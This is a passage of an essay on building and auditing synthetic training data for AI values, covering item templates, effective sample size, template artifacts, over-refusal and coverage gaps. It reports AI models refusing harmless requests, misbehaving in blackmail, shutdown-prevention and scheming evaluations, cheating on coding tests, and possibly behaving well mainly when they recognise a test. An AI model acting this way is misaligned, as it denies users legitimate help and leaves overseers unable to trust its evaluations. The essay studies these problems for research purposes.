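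The scenarios could be alike even without a fixed template. In a first-round example, a gardener called Noah has trouble with a new customer and is unsure what to do. In a fifth-round example written from the same word list, Noah has trouble with a new family in town and is again unsure what to do. The later story has more characters and a clearer problem, but nearly the same plot.

### Pruning generated items

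*Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) describes AI-GENIE, a method that generates questionnaire items and removes redundant ones before anyone answers the questionnaire. It uses a sentence encoder to link items with similar meanings in a network, then repeatedly removes redundant items until each remaining item contributes something distinct. Next, it resamples the data many times and removes items that don't consistently land in the same cluster. In one application, to items about musical development, it predicted the same three clusters that other researchers had found in people's answers.

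This method would be useful for a first pass over a large set of scenarios, but I'd be wary of using it alone to choose training data. Two letting-agency scenarios that differ only in the agency's instruction have nearly the same overall meaning, so the method might remove one as redundant. But the model learns from the pair that withholding information is sometimes acceptable and lying is not.

*What Reaches Expert Review* (2026) uses AI-GENIE to study a related problem. When items are easy to generate, most of the selection happens before experts see them, through the choice of model, the rules for accepting its output and the method for comparing meanings. Even if an expert panel approves every item it receives, nobody may have reviewed those earlier choices.

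*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) found only small earlier studies that gave people both human-written and AI-written questions. Two of these reported similar ranges of difficulty for both kinds. The paper was intended as the first large field study across a wide range of college subjects.

### Why siblings are not independent evidence

Items from the same model are siblings. If an assistant warns a tenant in Leeds about carbon monoxide, it will probably warn one in Bristol too, so the second result adds little information. Statisticians have a formula for this, which they use for surveys that sample several people from each household or several pupils from each school:

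effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of items, *m* is the number of siblings from each item model, and *r* is the correlation between siblings' results. If *r* is 0, siblings are no more alike than unrelated items. If *r* is 1, they always give the same result, so each family counts as one item.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. Let σ² be the variance of one result. The sum of *m* siblings has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ², where the second term comes from the covariance between siblings. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average, (σ²/*m*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If the items were independent, that variance would be σ²/*m*, so the correlation has the same effect as dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

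Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 scenarios, 100 siblings from each of 100 item models, and *r* is 0.3. Then 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the test is about as informative as one with 10,000 / 30.7 ≈ 326 independent scenarios. If the model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios, the 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points. Treating all 10,000 scenarios as independent would give 0.6.

| Item models | Siblings from each | Total items | Effective sample size |
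|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 |

With 100 item models and a correlation of 0.3 between siblings, the effective size cannot exceed 100 / 0.3, or about 333, no matter how many siblings are generated. Writing more item models helps far more than adding siblings to existing ones.

The calculation assumes that every item model has the same number of siblings, that all results have the same variance, that *r* is the same in every family, and that results from different families are unrelated. It also assumes that the item models are a random sample of the target domain. If all 100 were about tenants, the effective size would still be 326, even though the results would provide almost no information about other situations. And *r* describes results, so nobody can determine it from the wording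 alone. Gierl and Lai's rephrasing made their questions share fewer words, but a candidate who can't recognise a strangulated hernia will probably get the question wrong however it is phrased.

The formula is only an analogy for training data, because it measures how precisely a sample estimates an average, which isn't what training does. A model may need many siblings before it learns anything from them, and differences between siblings can teach it what to ignore. The tenth sibling might help a great deal and the hundredth not at all, so no single value of *r* could describe them. Siblings can even do harm if the model learns the template's phrasing along with the value. So we can't say that a model trained on those 10,000 scenarios learns as much as it would from 326 independent ones. I still think the practical advice carries over, and a developer with 10,000 conversations to generate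 should usually prefer a thousand item models to a hundred.

The formula does apply directly when developers test the trained model. If they train on 90 siblings from each family and test on the other 10, a good score may show only that the model has learned those families. They should keep whole item models out of training and test on the scenarios generated from them.

### Safeguards in testing and in alignment data

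Test developers check generated items in three main ways, and the process that Kutasov and colleagues published for Anthropic's data has only partial equivalents:

| Safeguard | In testing | In Anthropic's published process |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of item models | Specialists choose the slots, values and constraints before software generates anything | Claude proposes the document types, prompt types and scenarios; no step has outside experts review them |
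| Field trials | People answer a sample of items, and developers drop or rewrite the failures | Developers evaluate the trained model, but do not try out each kind of scenario first |
| Checks on siblings | Developers pilot several items from each model and compare them | Claude drafts documents together to make them differ and rewrites recurring patterns; no step measures how alike the results are |

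Anthropic's process is better at reviewing individual items. Claude rewrites every document after comparing it with the constitution, and few testing programmes could give each generated question that much attention. But this can't replace a review of the item models, because a flaw in an item model affects every item generated from it, and each of those items may look fine on its own.

The missing field trial would take little work to add. Fu, Choe and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Automatic Item Generation*, piloted three items from each template in a large exam to see whether siblings performed alike. A developer could run the same kind of trial on the model about to be trained. For the letting agency, three siblings for each of the 24 combinations would need only 72 conversations. If the developer's model already responds well in all of them, training it on scenarios from this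 item model would add little. If it warns one tenant and not another when the radicals are the same, either some incidental is affecting its responses or its behaviour is erratic, and repeating each conversation a few times would show which.

Some test developers have tried using language models in place of human respondents. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had six models answer 20 algebra questions 150 times each. The questions' difficulty for GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.83 with their difficulty for students. But ability varied much less across one model's repeated answers than across students, with standard deviations of 0.29 to 0.58 compared with 0.98.

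Value training partly avoids this problem, because the developer wants to know about one model and can test it directly. But the results may not hold for its successor, so the developer would have to repeat the trial for each new model before reusing old scenarios.

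## Template artifacts: accidental patterns and how to find them

A template artifact is a regularity in generated data that comes from how a developer produced the data, and that a model can learn in place of the intended value. Google DeepMind found one while training its Gemini 3 Flash model to have certain good traits. To teach "appropriate agency", the researchers generated conversations in which a user asks an underspecified question and the model asks what the user means. Each conversation was reasonable, but after training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

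The fault was how often the same move occurred, so nobody could have found it by reviewing the conversations one at a time. A process that ends by scoring each document separately, as Anthropic's does, would have passed them all.

A coverage gap can cause an artifact, but artifacts also occur in data without gaps. Google DeepMind's conversations apparently lacked clear questions, which let the habit spread. But imagine a dataset with clear and unclear questions from every industry, in which every good answer opens with the same compliment. Adding more situations to that dataset would only add more compliments, because none were missing in the first place.

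Some patterns belong in the data. For example, every response to a tenant who reports a carbon monoxide leak should tell them to get out. To distinguish such patterns from artifacts, a developer can ask whether a different model following the same constitution would still produce them. If so, the pattern probably comes from the intended values. If not, it is probably one model's habit. The check isn't perfect, because models from different companies share some habits.

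Plain duplication is easier to deal with. Google DeepMind's process catches near-copies by deleting prompts whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are too close together. It can't catch the clarification habit, because the same request for more detail can follow questions as different as one about tax and one about baking.

### How "if X then Y" becomes "always Y"

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to the responses in the data. Suppose that a share *q* of the training conversations contain an unclear question, and the right response is to ask for clarification. The rest contain a clear question, and the right response is to answer it. A model that can tell the two apart makes the right choice every time, so this choice adds nothing to its loss. A model that ignores the question can do no better than ask with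 probability *q*, which costs it an average of

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits

per conversation. H(*q*) is therefore everything the model gains by learning when to ask.

| Share of unclear questions (*q*) | Gain from learning when to ask (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the bottom row, "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask" fit the data equally well. Training still raises the probability of asking, and nothing in the data lowers it for clear questions. Google DeepMind explains its own failure the same way, and says more generally that if every conversation is an opportunity to show a trait, the model learns to show it whether or not there is an opportunity.

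The formula describes a single choice and leaves out the model's earlier training. A real model already answers clear questions when this training starts, and developers usually mix in ordinary conversations. Google DeepMind found that mixing in its regular fine-tuning data helped a lot with the side effects of narrow synthetic data. Its best trait document also explained when not to follow a trait and how to weigh traits against each other, but the researchers didn't test how much these explanations contributed.

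Mixing in ordinary data doesn't always keep the habit from spreading, though. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, so refusals made up less than 5% of the data. Yet in the early and middle stages of training, the smallest model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10%.

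Lu and colleagues explain this by the similarity between prompts. Training on one prompt also makes the same response more likely for another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two would change the model's parameters. By this measure, harmful requests are very similar to harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a python process". By the end of training, the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful requests, but also over 20% of the harmless ones that sounded alarming.

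### Stock refusals

Refusals are the best-studied artifact in safety training, partly because they are so repetitive. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted the first five words of each response. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses to ordinary instructions and over 20% to harmful ones. Half of one model's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

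A repetitive opening could be harmless, so the useful experiment is to change it and retrain. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 harmful requests with refusals and separated each refusal into a stock statement and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then trained copies of several models on different versions of these responses, always alongside 1,024 ordinary instructions. Afterwards they asked harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, using two test sets called XSTest and OKTest. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

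| Training responses to harmful requests | Answers harmless questions (XSTest) | Answers harmless questions (OKTest) | Complies with harmful requests (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% |
| One of 15 rewordings of the refusal, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% |

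The most striking result is in the second row, where a polite phrase with no hint of refusal did almost as much damage as the refusal itself. One likely reason is that only the responses to harmful requests began with the phrase, so a model that started with it went on to explain why it wouldn't help.

The third row matters more for data design, because rewording is the obvious remedy for repetition. On XSTest, using fifteen rewordings closed only half of the gap between stock refusals and explanations alone. The words varied, but every response still began by declining. Dropping the refusal statement made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a second set of these requests, the model trained on explanations alone complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the model trained on stock refusals.

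Kim and Kim also tested whether the model learns to associate the stock phrase with particular words. They added the phrase only to responses whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting (photographs, for instance), down from 88%. Models trained with the phrase attached to other words still answered at least 88%. For "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the phrase was attached to any of the other four words. Only six points of that drop seem specific to "money", which is three of the 50 questions asked per word.

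Models can also easily lose fixed refusals during later training. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence about something unrelated. The models learned both within about 100 training steps and reproduced them almost perfectly for new harmful requests, so learning to refuse in this way looks much like learning an arbitrary string. In a separate experiment, they followed safety training with training on 10,000 harmless instructions. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of harmful responses from 42% to 80% when the safety training had used fixed refusals, and from 35% to 61% when it had used responses that discussed what was wrong with each request. The varied responses held up better, but a model that gives harmful answers 61% of the time has still lost most of its safety training.

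### Scanning a dataset for patterns

A developer who suspects a stock phrase can search for it. Finding a pattern that nobody suspects is harder, and Google DeepMind built a procedure for this that runs after each round of data generation:

1. Scan. The developer joins transcripts into batches and asks a language model which structures, rhetorical moves and behaviours recur within each batch.
2. Cluster. The lists from all the scans go into one pool. The procedure keeps patterns that turned up in more than one scan and merges those that describe the same thing.
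3. Count. Each remaining pattern becomes an instruction for an automated grader, which counts matches in a larger sample. The grader has a broad threshold for patterns that are loosely present and a strict one for unmistakable cases.

The scan works on batches because a model that reads one transcript at a time has the same problem as a human reviewer. The count is needed because a language model asked to find patterns will always find some, and a few striking examples may not mean a pattern is common. In documents about Gemini, the procedure found a stock plot in which a character criticises something Gemini did, then suddenly realises it was right. The researchers think this plot gave the model a muddled signal.

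They also used the procedure to investigate why a version of Gemini had been doing worse on a test in which an AI plays a therapist and another model plays a client who tries to get the therapist to confirm a delusion. They found that many training responses opened by validating the user's feelings. This seemed a natural explanation, because a response that starts by sympathising can easily end up agreeing.

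To check this, the researchers chose two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data: validating openings, and openings that immediately agree or disagree with the user's premise. For each pattern, they removed every conversation containing it and retrained the model.

| Measure | Full synthetic data | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that open with a direct answer | 52% | 41% |
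| Responses that open with validation | 26% | 20% |
| Confirmation of delusions | Much better than with no synthetic data | About the same as with the full data |

The explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete, because removing the validating openings did not make the model less likely to confirm delusions. A developer who had skipped the retraining would have deleted a fifth of the data for no benefit on that test. But the model had clearly absorbed both patterns, and the test scores didn't reflect this. Evaluation results can therefore look fine even when the model has picked up habits that matter in situations the evaluation doesn't cover.

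Each pattern fell by only about a fifth to a quarter after the developers removed the conversations containing it. Most of the habit must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the ordinary training data or from examples that the grader missed. Deleting whole conversations could also create a coverage gap, because those that open with validation probably involve more distressed users than the rest. Rewriting only the opening sentence would avoid this.

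A rate of 26% for sympathetic openings could be too high or about right, since real advice-givers often open with sympathy too. A developer can compare the count with the rate in good human conversations. It also helps to count separately for each facet value. A phrase that appears in only 5% of a dataset may appear in 60% of the scenarios where another AI gives the instructions, and the model could easily learn to associate the two.

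### Anthropic's instructions to its generator

Kutasov and colleagues try to prevent patterns by telling Claude which ones to avoid. They complain about "You are" openings, common names, and simulated users who start with "Hi there", introduce themselves by name, and write long, well-organised messages that explain all the circumstances. Real people tend to ask a question with little context, or to dump information in no particular order. This matters because a model that has only made ethical choices with every relevant fact laid out may choose badly when it has to notice that a fact is missing.

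These instructions only address patterns that somebody has already spotted. They may also create new ones, because a model told to avoid the names Chen and Johnson may switch to the next most likely name. The measured benefit is small so far. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the prompt-rewriting step, misbehaviour in honeypot evaluations rose to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Given Google DeepMind's experience, that result doesn't rule out effects on behaviour those evaluations don't measure.

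### Hiding part of the input

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) described accidental patterns in data for a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and they often used words like "nobody" when asked for a contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got about two thirds of the answers right on the best-known dataset, compared with one third for guessing.

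The same trick works on value training data. The developer trains a small classifier to predict the type of response, such as helping or refusing, from a part of the prompt that shouldn't determine it. Suppose half of the scenarios call for refusal and the other half call for helping, and the system prompt opens with "You are" in 80% of the refusal scenarios and 30% of the others. A classifier can then be right 75% of the time by predicting "refuse" when those two words appear and "help" when they don't. A model trained on this data could use the same words in place of the user's intent.

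Some parts of a prompt should be informative, so a high score only identifies where to check for artifacts. A low score doesn't rule them out. If every conversation in the dataset ends with a request for clarification, the classifier has no variation to predict and misses the pattern. To find artifacts this extreme, developers have to compare the dataset with other data.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, replace each word of a harmful request, one at a time, with a neutral marker and measure how much a safety-trained model's probability of refusing changes. The words whose replacement changes it most become candidates for shortcuts. Another language model then writes harmless requests that use the same words, such as a question about SQL injection (a way of attacking databases) from someone defending a website.

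These requests can serve as a test, and Liu and colleagues also train on them. After ordinary safety training by reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 74% of questions across three sets of harmless questions. Their full method, which also trains the model to respond the same way without the standard formatting around the request, cut this to 31%. When they left out the contrasting requests, the rate was 70%, so those requests account for nearly all of the improvement. We would expect this from the table of gains, because a word that appears in both harmful and harmless requests no longer determines which response is right.

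### Changing the surface or the substance

A minimal edit changes only one thing about a prompt. The model's behavior should change if the edit alters the substance of the request, but not if it alters only the phrasing. For example, the model should ask a clarifying question in response to both "Book me a table somewhere nice" and "could u get us a table, somewhere nice", but not "Book me a table for two at Rossi's at eight tonight". A model that asks for clarification in all three cases has learned to ask questions without learning that their purpose is to get missing details.

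Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used edits of both kinds to see whether models associate sentence structure with subject matter. They took facts derived from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in and what genre a work belongs to, and gave each type of fact its own grammatical template. After training open models called OLMo 2 on these sentences, they tested them with edited prompts. They also swapped templates, so that a question about a country might have the structure the model had learned for genres. These are the accuracies for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

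| Edit to the prompt | Usual template for the subject | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed the model's accuracy, but using another subject's template cut it by more than half. The smaller models showed the same pattern. The model evidently relied more on the sentence's structure than on its meaning, although the words still had to make some sense.

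The experiment made this link easy to learn, because the sentences said only vaguely that two things were related, and the template was one of the few clues to which fact the researchers wanted. It shows that models readily learn such a link when it is present, but not how often ordinary data contains one. Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in released models. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short texts with synonyms swapped in, its accuracy was 69% on templates counted as familiar and 36% on the others. But they had sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, so some of that difference comes from the sorting itself.

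A designer of value training data could easily create this kind of link by accident. If one template produces all the tool-use scenarios and another produces all the advice conversations, each kind of situation has its own sentence structure. A model might then be careful with tools only when the prompt has the sentence structure of the tool-use template.

Holding out whole templates can reveal such a problem even when nobody knows which pattern is responsible, and it also keeps siblings from inflating a test score. The developer compares how the model behaves on new siblings from the training templates and on scenarios from the held-out templates. If it misbehaves in 2% of the new siblings and 14% of the held-out scenarios, much of its good behavior depends on something the siblings share. That could be their wording, or it could be that they cover easier situations, so both sets should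 have the same mix of facet values. The test also fails if every template has the same artifact, which is likely when one language model wrote them all. Having a different model or a person write the held-out templates makes the test more informative.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a hard case because the accidental pattern may be the situation itself. After the blackmail results, Anthropic had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like its honeypot evaluations and trained on responses in which the model didn't misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues state that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on these scenarios.

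A model could learn from such data to behave well whenever it is tempted, or only when it recognises the staging. Both lessons produce the same scores on any test with the same staging, which is why Kutasov and colleagues now consider this training risky. It can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. In the clarification problem a habit spreads everywhere, but here good conduct may appear only in scenes that resemble the training set.

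Sonnet 4.5's results fit both possibilities. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model acted deceptively twice across about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of honeypots. The model was also significantly more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that the model had openly recognised all three core scenarios as tests. The set consisted of many variants of those three, too similar to count as separate evidence, so Anthropic assumed that the model silently recognised the rest.

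Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the tests used to evaluate it, and the AI safety researchers Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argue that this taught the model to recognize tests. Sonnet 4.5 mentions that it might be in a test much more often than Sonnet 4 did, and this recognition seems to cause some of its good behaviour in tests. If all of this is right, its scores improved more than its values did.

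Experimental evidence suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that responded to the staged emails in the blackmail scenario. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests less and sometimes misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounts for only part of the improvement. That part may be smaller than it seems, because one of the patterns related to evaluations was an "AI safety" feature, as Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Suppressing that feature could make a model think less about safety in general, and so behave worse whether or not it suspected a test.

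The evidence about where the recognition came from is weaker. Anthropic found that it grew during training, which fits the argument but doesn't show that the honeypots caused it. A comparison with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, helps a little, because Anthropic did not train it on the honeypots. In later tests that simulated opportunities to sabotage research, a preview version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 17% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36% for Sonnet 4.5. But when researchers asked the two models directly to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better. The honeypots may therefore have affected how readily a model voices suspicion more than how well it can recognise a test. The two models also differ in many other ways that could explain these results.

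Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini became more aware of their situation while they were being trained not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). Neither model was trained on Anthropic's honeypots, which is evidence that honeypots are not the only cause, though the result fits a broader claim that alignment training tends to teach models what alignment tests look like. In another talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says his understanding is that Sonnet 4.5's awareness came mostly from alignment training, unlike that of earlier OpenAI models.

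It's also possible that the model noticed the scenarios were implausible. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested how easy such scenarios are to recognise. They showed a language model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. Indistinguishable tests would pass as real half the time. Simulated coding tasks passed in 4.6% of pairs, rising to 32.8% when the model writing the test could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. For a scenario in which the model being tested could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

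So the shutdown scenario looked like a test mostly because of its plot, which more realistic details can't fix. Real conversations with harmful requests also looked more like tests to Sonnet 4.5 than ordinary ones did. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias, which suggests that a model's own training influences what looks like a test to it.

The honeypots probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't make it likely that they were the main cause. To test this directly, a developer could train two copies of the same partly trained model, one on honeypots and the other on the same number of unrelated examples, then compare how often each shows suspicion of being tested, in both new scenarios and real conversations.

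The usual methods for finding artifacts are less helpful here. A developer can change the names, the industry and the style of the emails, but can't remove the temptation without removing the test. Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that Sonnet 4.5 behaved more consistently than earlier models across variations of the same simulated conversation. This is only mildly reassuring, because all the variations may have looked like tests. Kissane and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. Making their coding tasks more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, although a judge could still identify the test in about two thirds of pairs.

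Training data can avoid some of the problem by making temptations less dramatic. Most real opportunities to misbehave are mundane, such as a report that would look better without one failed check, and don't involve a rival system, an affair or a deadline that afternoon. If the data includes many of these, along with dramatic scenes that offer no opportunity to misbehave, drama is no longer a reliable sign that the model should behave especially well.

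## Coverage gaps: finding the situations the data misses

To find coverage gaps, a developer can compare the data with a design or a sample of real conversations, or audit the trained model. Gaps come in four kinds, illustrated here with the honesty design and its five facets (user, request, tools, stakes and oversight):

| Kind of gap | Example | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value of a known facet | Another AI never gives the instructions | Counting examples of each value |
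| Missing combination | The model never edits records unchecked where someone could be injured | Counting examples of each combination |
| Missing facet | Every conversation ends after one reply | Comparison with real conversations; audits of the trained model |
| Present but too rare | Only 3 scenarios in 100,000 involve invented evidence | Counting against a minimum, which has to come from training experiments |

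### Counting examples against the design

A language model can label each finished conversation with its facet values, and software can count the labels. This is worth doing even if a covering array fixed the values in advance, because the model that writes the text may depart from the plan. For example, it may add a helpful supervisor even when told that nobody checks the assistant's work.

Labelling errors can hide a gap. If the labeller wrongly reports unchecked work in 1% of conversations, a dataset of 100,000 conversations with no unchecked work will seem to have 1,000 examples of it. Someone should read a sample of the conversations behind every small count.

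For situations that are present but too rare, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose choosing a minimum number of examples and adding up the probability of every kind of situation that falls below it. In value training data, the developer's weights can take the place of the probabilities:

| Kind of situation | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in chat | 60% | 8,000 |
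| Searching files | 25% | 1,900 |
| Sending email | 10% | 95 |
| Editing records | 5% | 5 |

The blind-spot mass is 0% with a minimum of one example, 5% with a minimum of 10, and 15% with a minimum of 100.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many examples it takes to train an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for instance to detect harmful replies. When the synthetic training conversations were all of the same kind as the test conversations, a probe typically made half of its eventual improvement within 7 to 11 examples. Changing how a model behaves is a much harder task and may take far more examples, because a probe only has to pick out something the model already represents.

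### Comparing the data with real conversations

To find a missing facet, a developer needs text that wasn't written to fit the design, such as real conversations. A sentence encoder maps each real and generated conversation to a point in space, and the developer counts how many real conversations have a generated one nearby.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, compare two ways of defining "nearby", both developed for images:

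- Recall draws a sphere around each generated example, just large enough to reach its *k*th nearest generated neighbour. The score is the share of real examples that fall inside at least one sphere.
- Coverage draws the spheres around the real examples, each reaching its *k*th nearest real neighbour. The score is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated example. ("Neighbour coverage" is a safer name, since a dataset can score well on it and still cover the target domain badly.)

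Imagine five real conversations on a line, at positions 10, 20, 30, 70 and 80. The first three are ordinary chats, and in the last two the model uses tools. A developer has generated three conversations, at 14, 22 and 28. With *k* = 1, every real conversation's sphere reaches 10 units in each direction:

| Real conversation | Its sphere | Generated conversations inside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 20 | 14 |
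| 20 | 10 to 30 | 14, 22, 28 |
| 30 | 20 to 40 | 22, 28 |
| 70 | 60 to 80 | None |
| 80 | 70 to 90 | None |

Neighbour coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Recall is also 60%, because the spheres around the generated conversations contain only the three chats. If the developer adds a bizarre scenario at position 120, its nearest generated neighbour is 92 units away, so its sphere stretches from 28 to 212 and includes the real conversations at 30, 70 and 80. Recall rises to 100%, although the generated data still has nothing like the tool-use conversations. Neighbour coverage stays at 60%. Recall's sensitivity to outliers is one reason why Naeem and colleagues prefer neighbour coverage.

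The list of uncovered conversations is more useful than the score. Someone who reads the conversations at 70 and 80 may notice that both involve tools, even if the design never included tools as a facet.

Even a perfect dataset would not score 100%. If the real and generated examples came from the same distribution and were equally numerous, each of a real example's nearest neighbours would be about equally likely to be real or generated. All *k* would be real with probability about 1/2ᵏ, so the expected score is 50% for *k* = 1 and 97% for *k* = 5. Having ten times as many generated examples raises the expected score for *k* = 1 to about 91%, so scores are comparable only between samples of the same size.

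In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested recall, coverage and several later measures on artificial data where they knew what a good measure should show. Every measure failed many of the tests. One test used two datasets that matched in many dimensions and differed in one. Sets of value training data could easily differ this way, because two conversations can share a topic, style and length and differ only in who checks the model's work. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a revised measure in response, but no measure can detect a difference that the encoder leaves out.

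The choice of real conversations matters at least as much. WildChat probably over-represents people interested in technology, according to *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), because its conversations came through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that a uniform sample of WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many of the users talk only about coding. WildChat is large enough for a developer to select a more varied subset, but the developer must first decide which kinds of variety matter.

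Comparing synthetic data with real data can also reveal gaps in how conversations develop. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared synthetic counselling dialogues with ESConv, a set of real emotional-support conversations, by tracing how the client's distress changed. In one synthetic dataset most clients calmed down steadily, and in two others most stayed distressed to the end. Generating more dialogues by the same process may vary the wording without adding new patterns of change. The datasets with a broader range of patterns were generated using structured plans or counselling stages, in effect giving the writer another facet.

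### How much the generator has left to produce

A developer may also want to know whether generating more scenarios would add new types. I. J. Good published the usual estimate in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If *f*₁ of *n* scenarios are each the only one of their type, the probability that the next scenario belongs to a new type is roughly *f*₁/*n*. For example, if 400 of 10,000 generated scenarios are each the only one of their type, the next scenario has about a 4% chance of belonging to a new type.

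We can see why by removing each scenario in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. The type is missing for exactly the 400 singletons, which are 4% of the scenarios. If the next scenario is drawn the same way, it also has about a 4% chance of being a new type.

A small share of the output can contain many types. A related estimate by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound of *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) on the number of unseen types, where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If about 400 types appeared once and 200 appeared twice, at least about 400 types would remain unseen.

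Both figures describe only what the generator would produce if it kept running. A generator that never writes about tool use and cycles through the same 500 chat topics would probably have no singletons left after 10,000 scenarios, so the estimate would be 0%. This would correctly show that more scenarios from the same generator are pointless, but it would give no information about situations the generator never produces.

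The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to text sampled from language models, notes that grouping by wording counts paraphrases as separate types and so inflates the estimate. If every scenario counts as its own type, the estimate is 100%. Pal and colleagues' measure of thin coverage likewise rose as they divided sensor recordings of human movement into 14, 44 and then 78 states. In hospital records, they put about 95% of the probability in diagnoses with fewer than five examples, partly because they had sorted only 275 admissions into detailed diagnosis codes. For value training data, a sensible rule is to treat two scenarios as different types when they differ in a radical, a feature that changes the right response or makes it harder to give.

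The scenarios must also be independent draws. Deleting near-copies, as Google DeepMind does, turns repeated types into types that appear only once and raises the estimate, so the developer should calculate it from the raw output.

The method is arguably more useful on real conversations. If a reference set of 10,000 randomly chosen real conversations contained 400 whose type appeared only once, about 4% of real use would belong to types missing from the set. A developer would then know that synthetic data matching the set perfectly could still miss roughly that share of real use.

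### Thin coverage and no overlap

A developer can often make up for thin coverage by generating more data, but more data from the same generator won't cover situations it never produces. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, formalize this distinction for a binary classifier trained on synthetic examples and used on real ones. They assume that an input's correct label is the same whether the input is synthetic or real.

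With full overlap, every part of the real distribution has some chance of appearing in the synthetic data. If no situation is more than, say, ten times as common in reality as in the synthetic data, adding synthetic examples reduces the error at the same rate as adding real ones, apart from a constant factor. In a simple test with points on a plane, a classifier trained on synthetic points learned slightly more slowly than one trained on real points, and its results varied much more from run to run when the training set was small. Odunlami and colleagues therefore recommend using many more synthetic examples than would be needed if the examples were real.

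When synthetic data overlaps only partly with real situations, or not at all, some real situations can never appear in it. A flexible enough classifier can then be almost perfect on the synthetic data and wrong about nearly all of the missing situations. No amount of synthetic testing can reveal this, because two classifiers that differ only on the missing situations get identical scores on every synthetic test.

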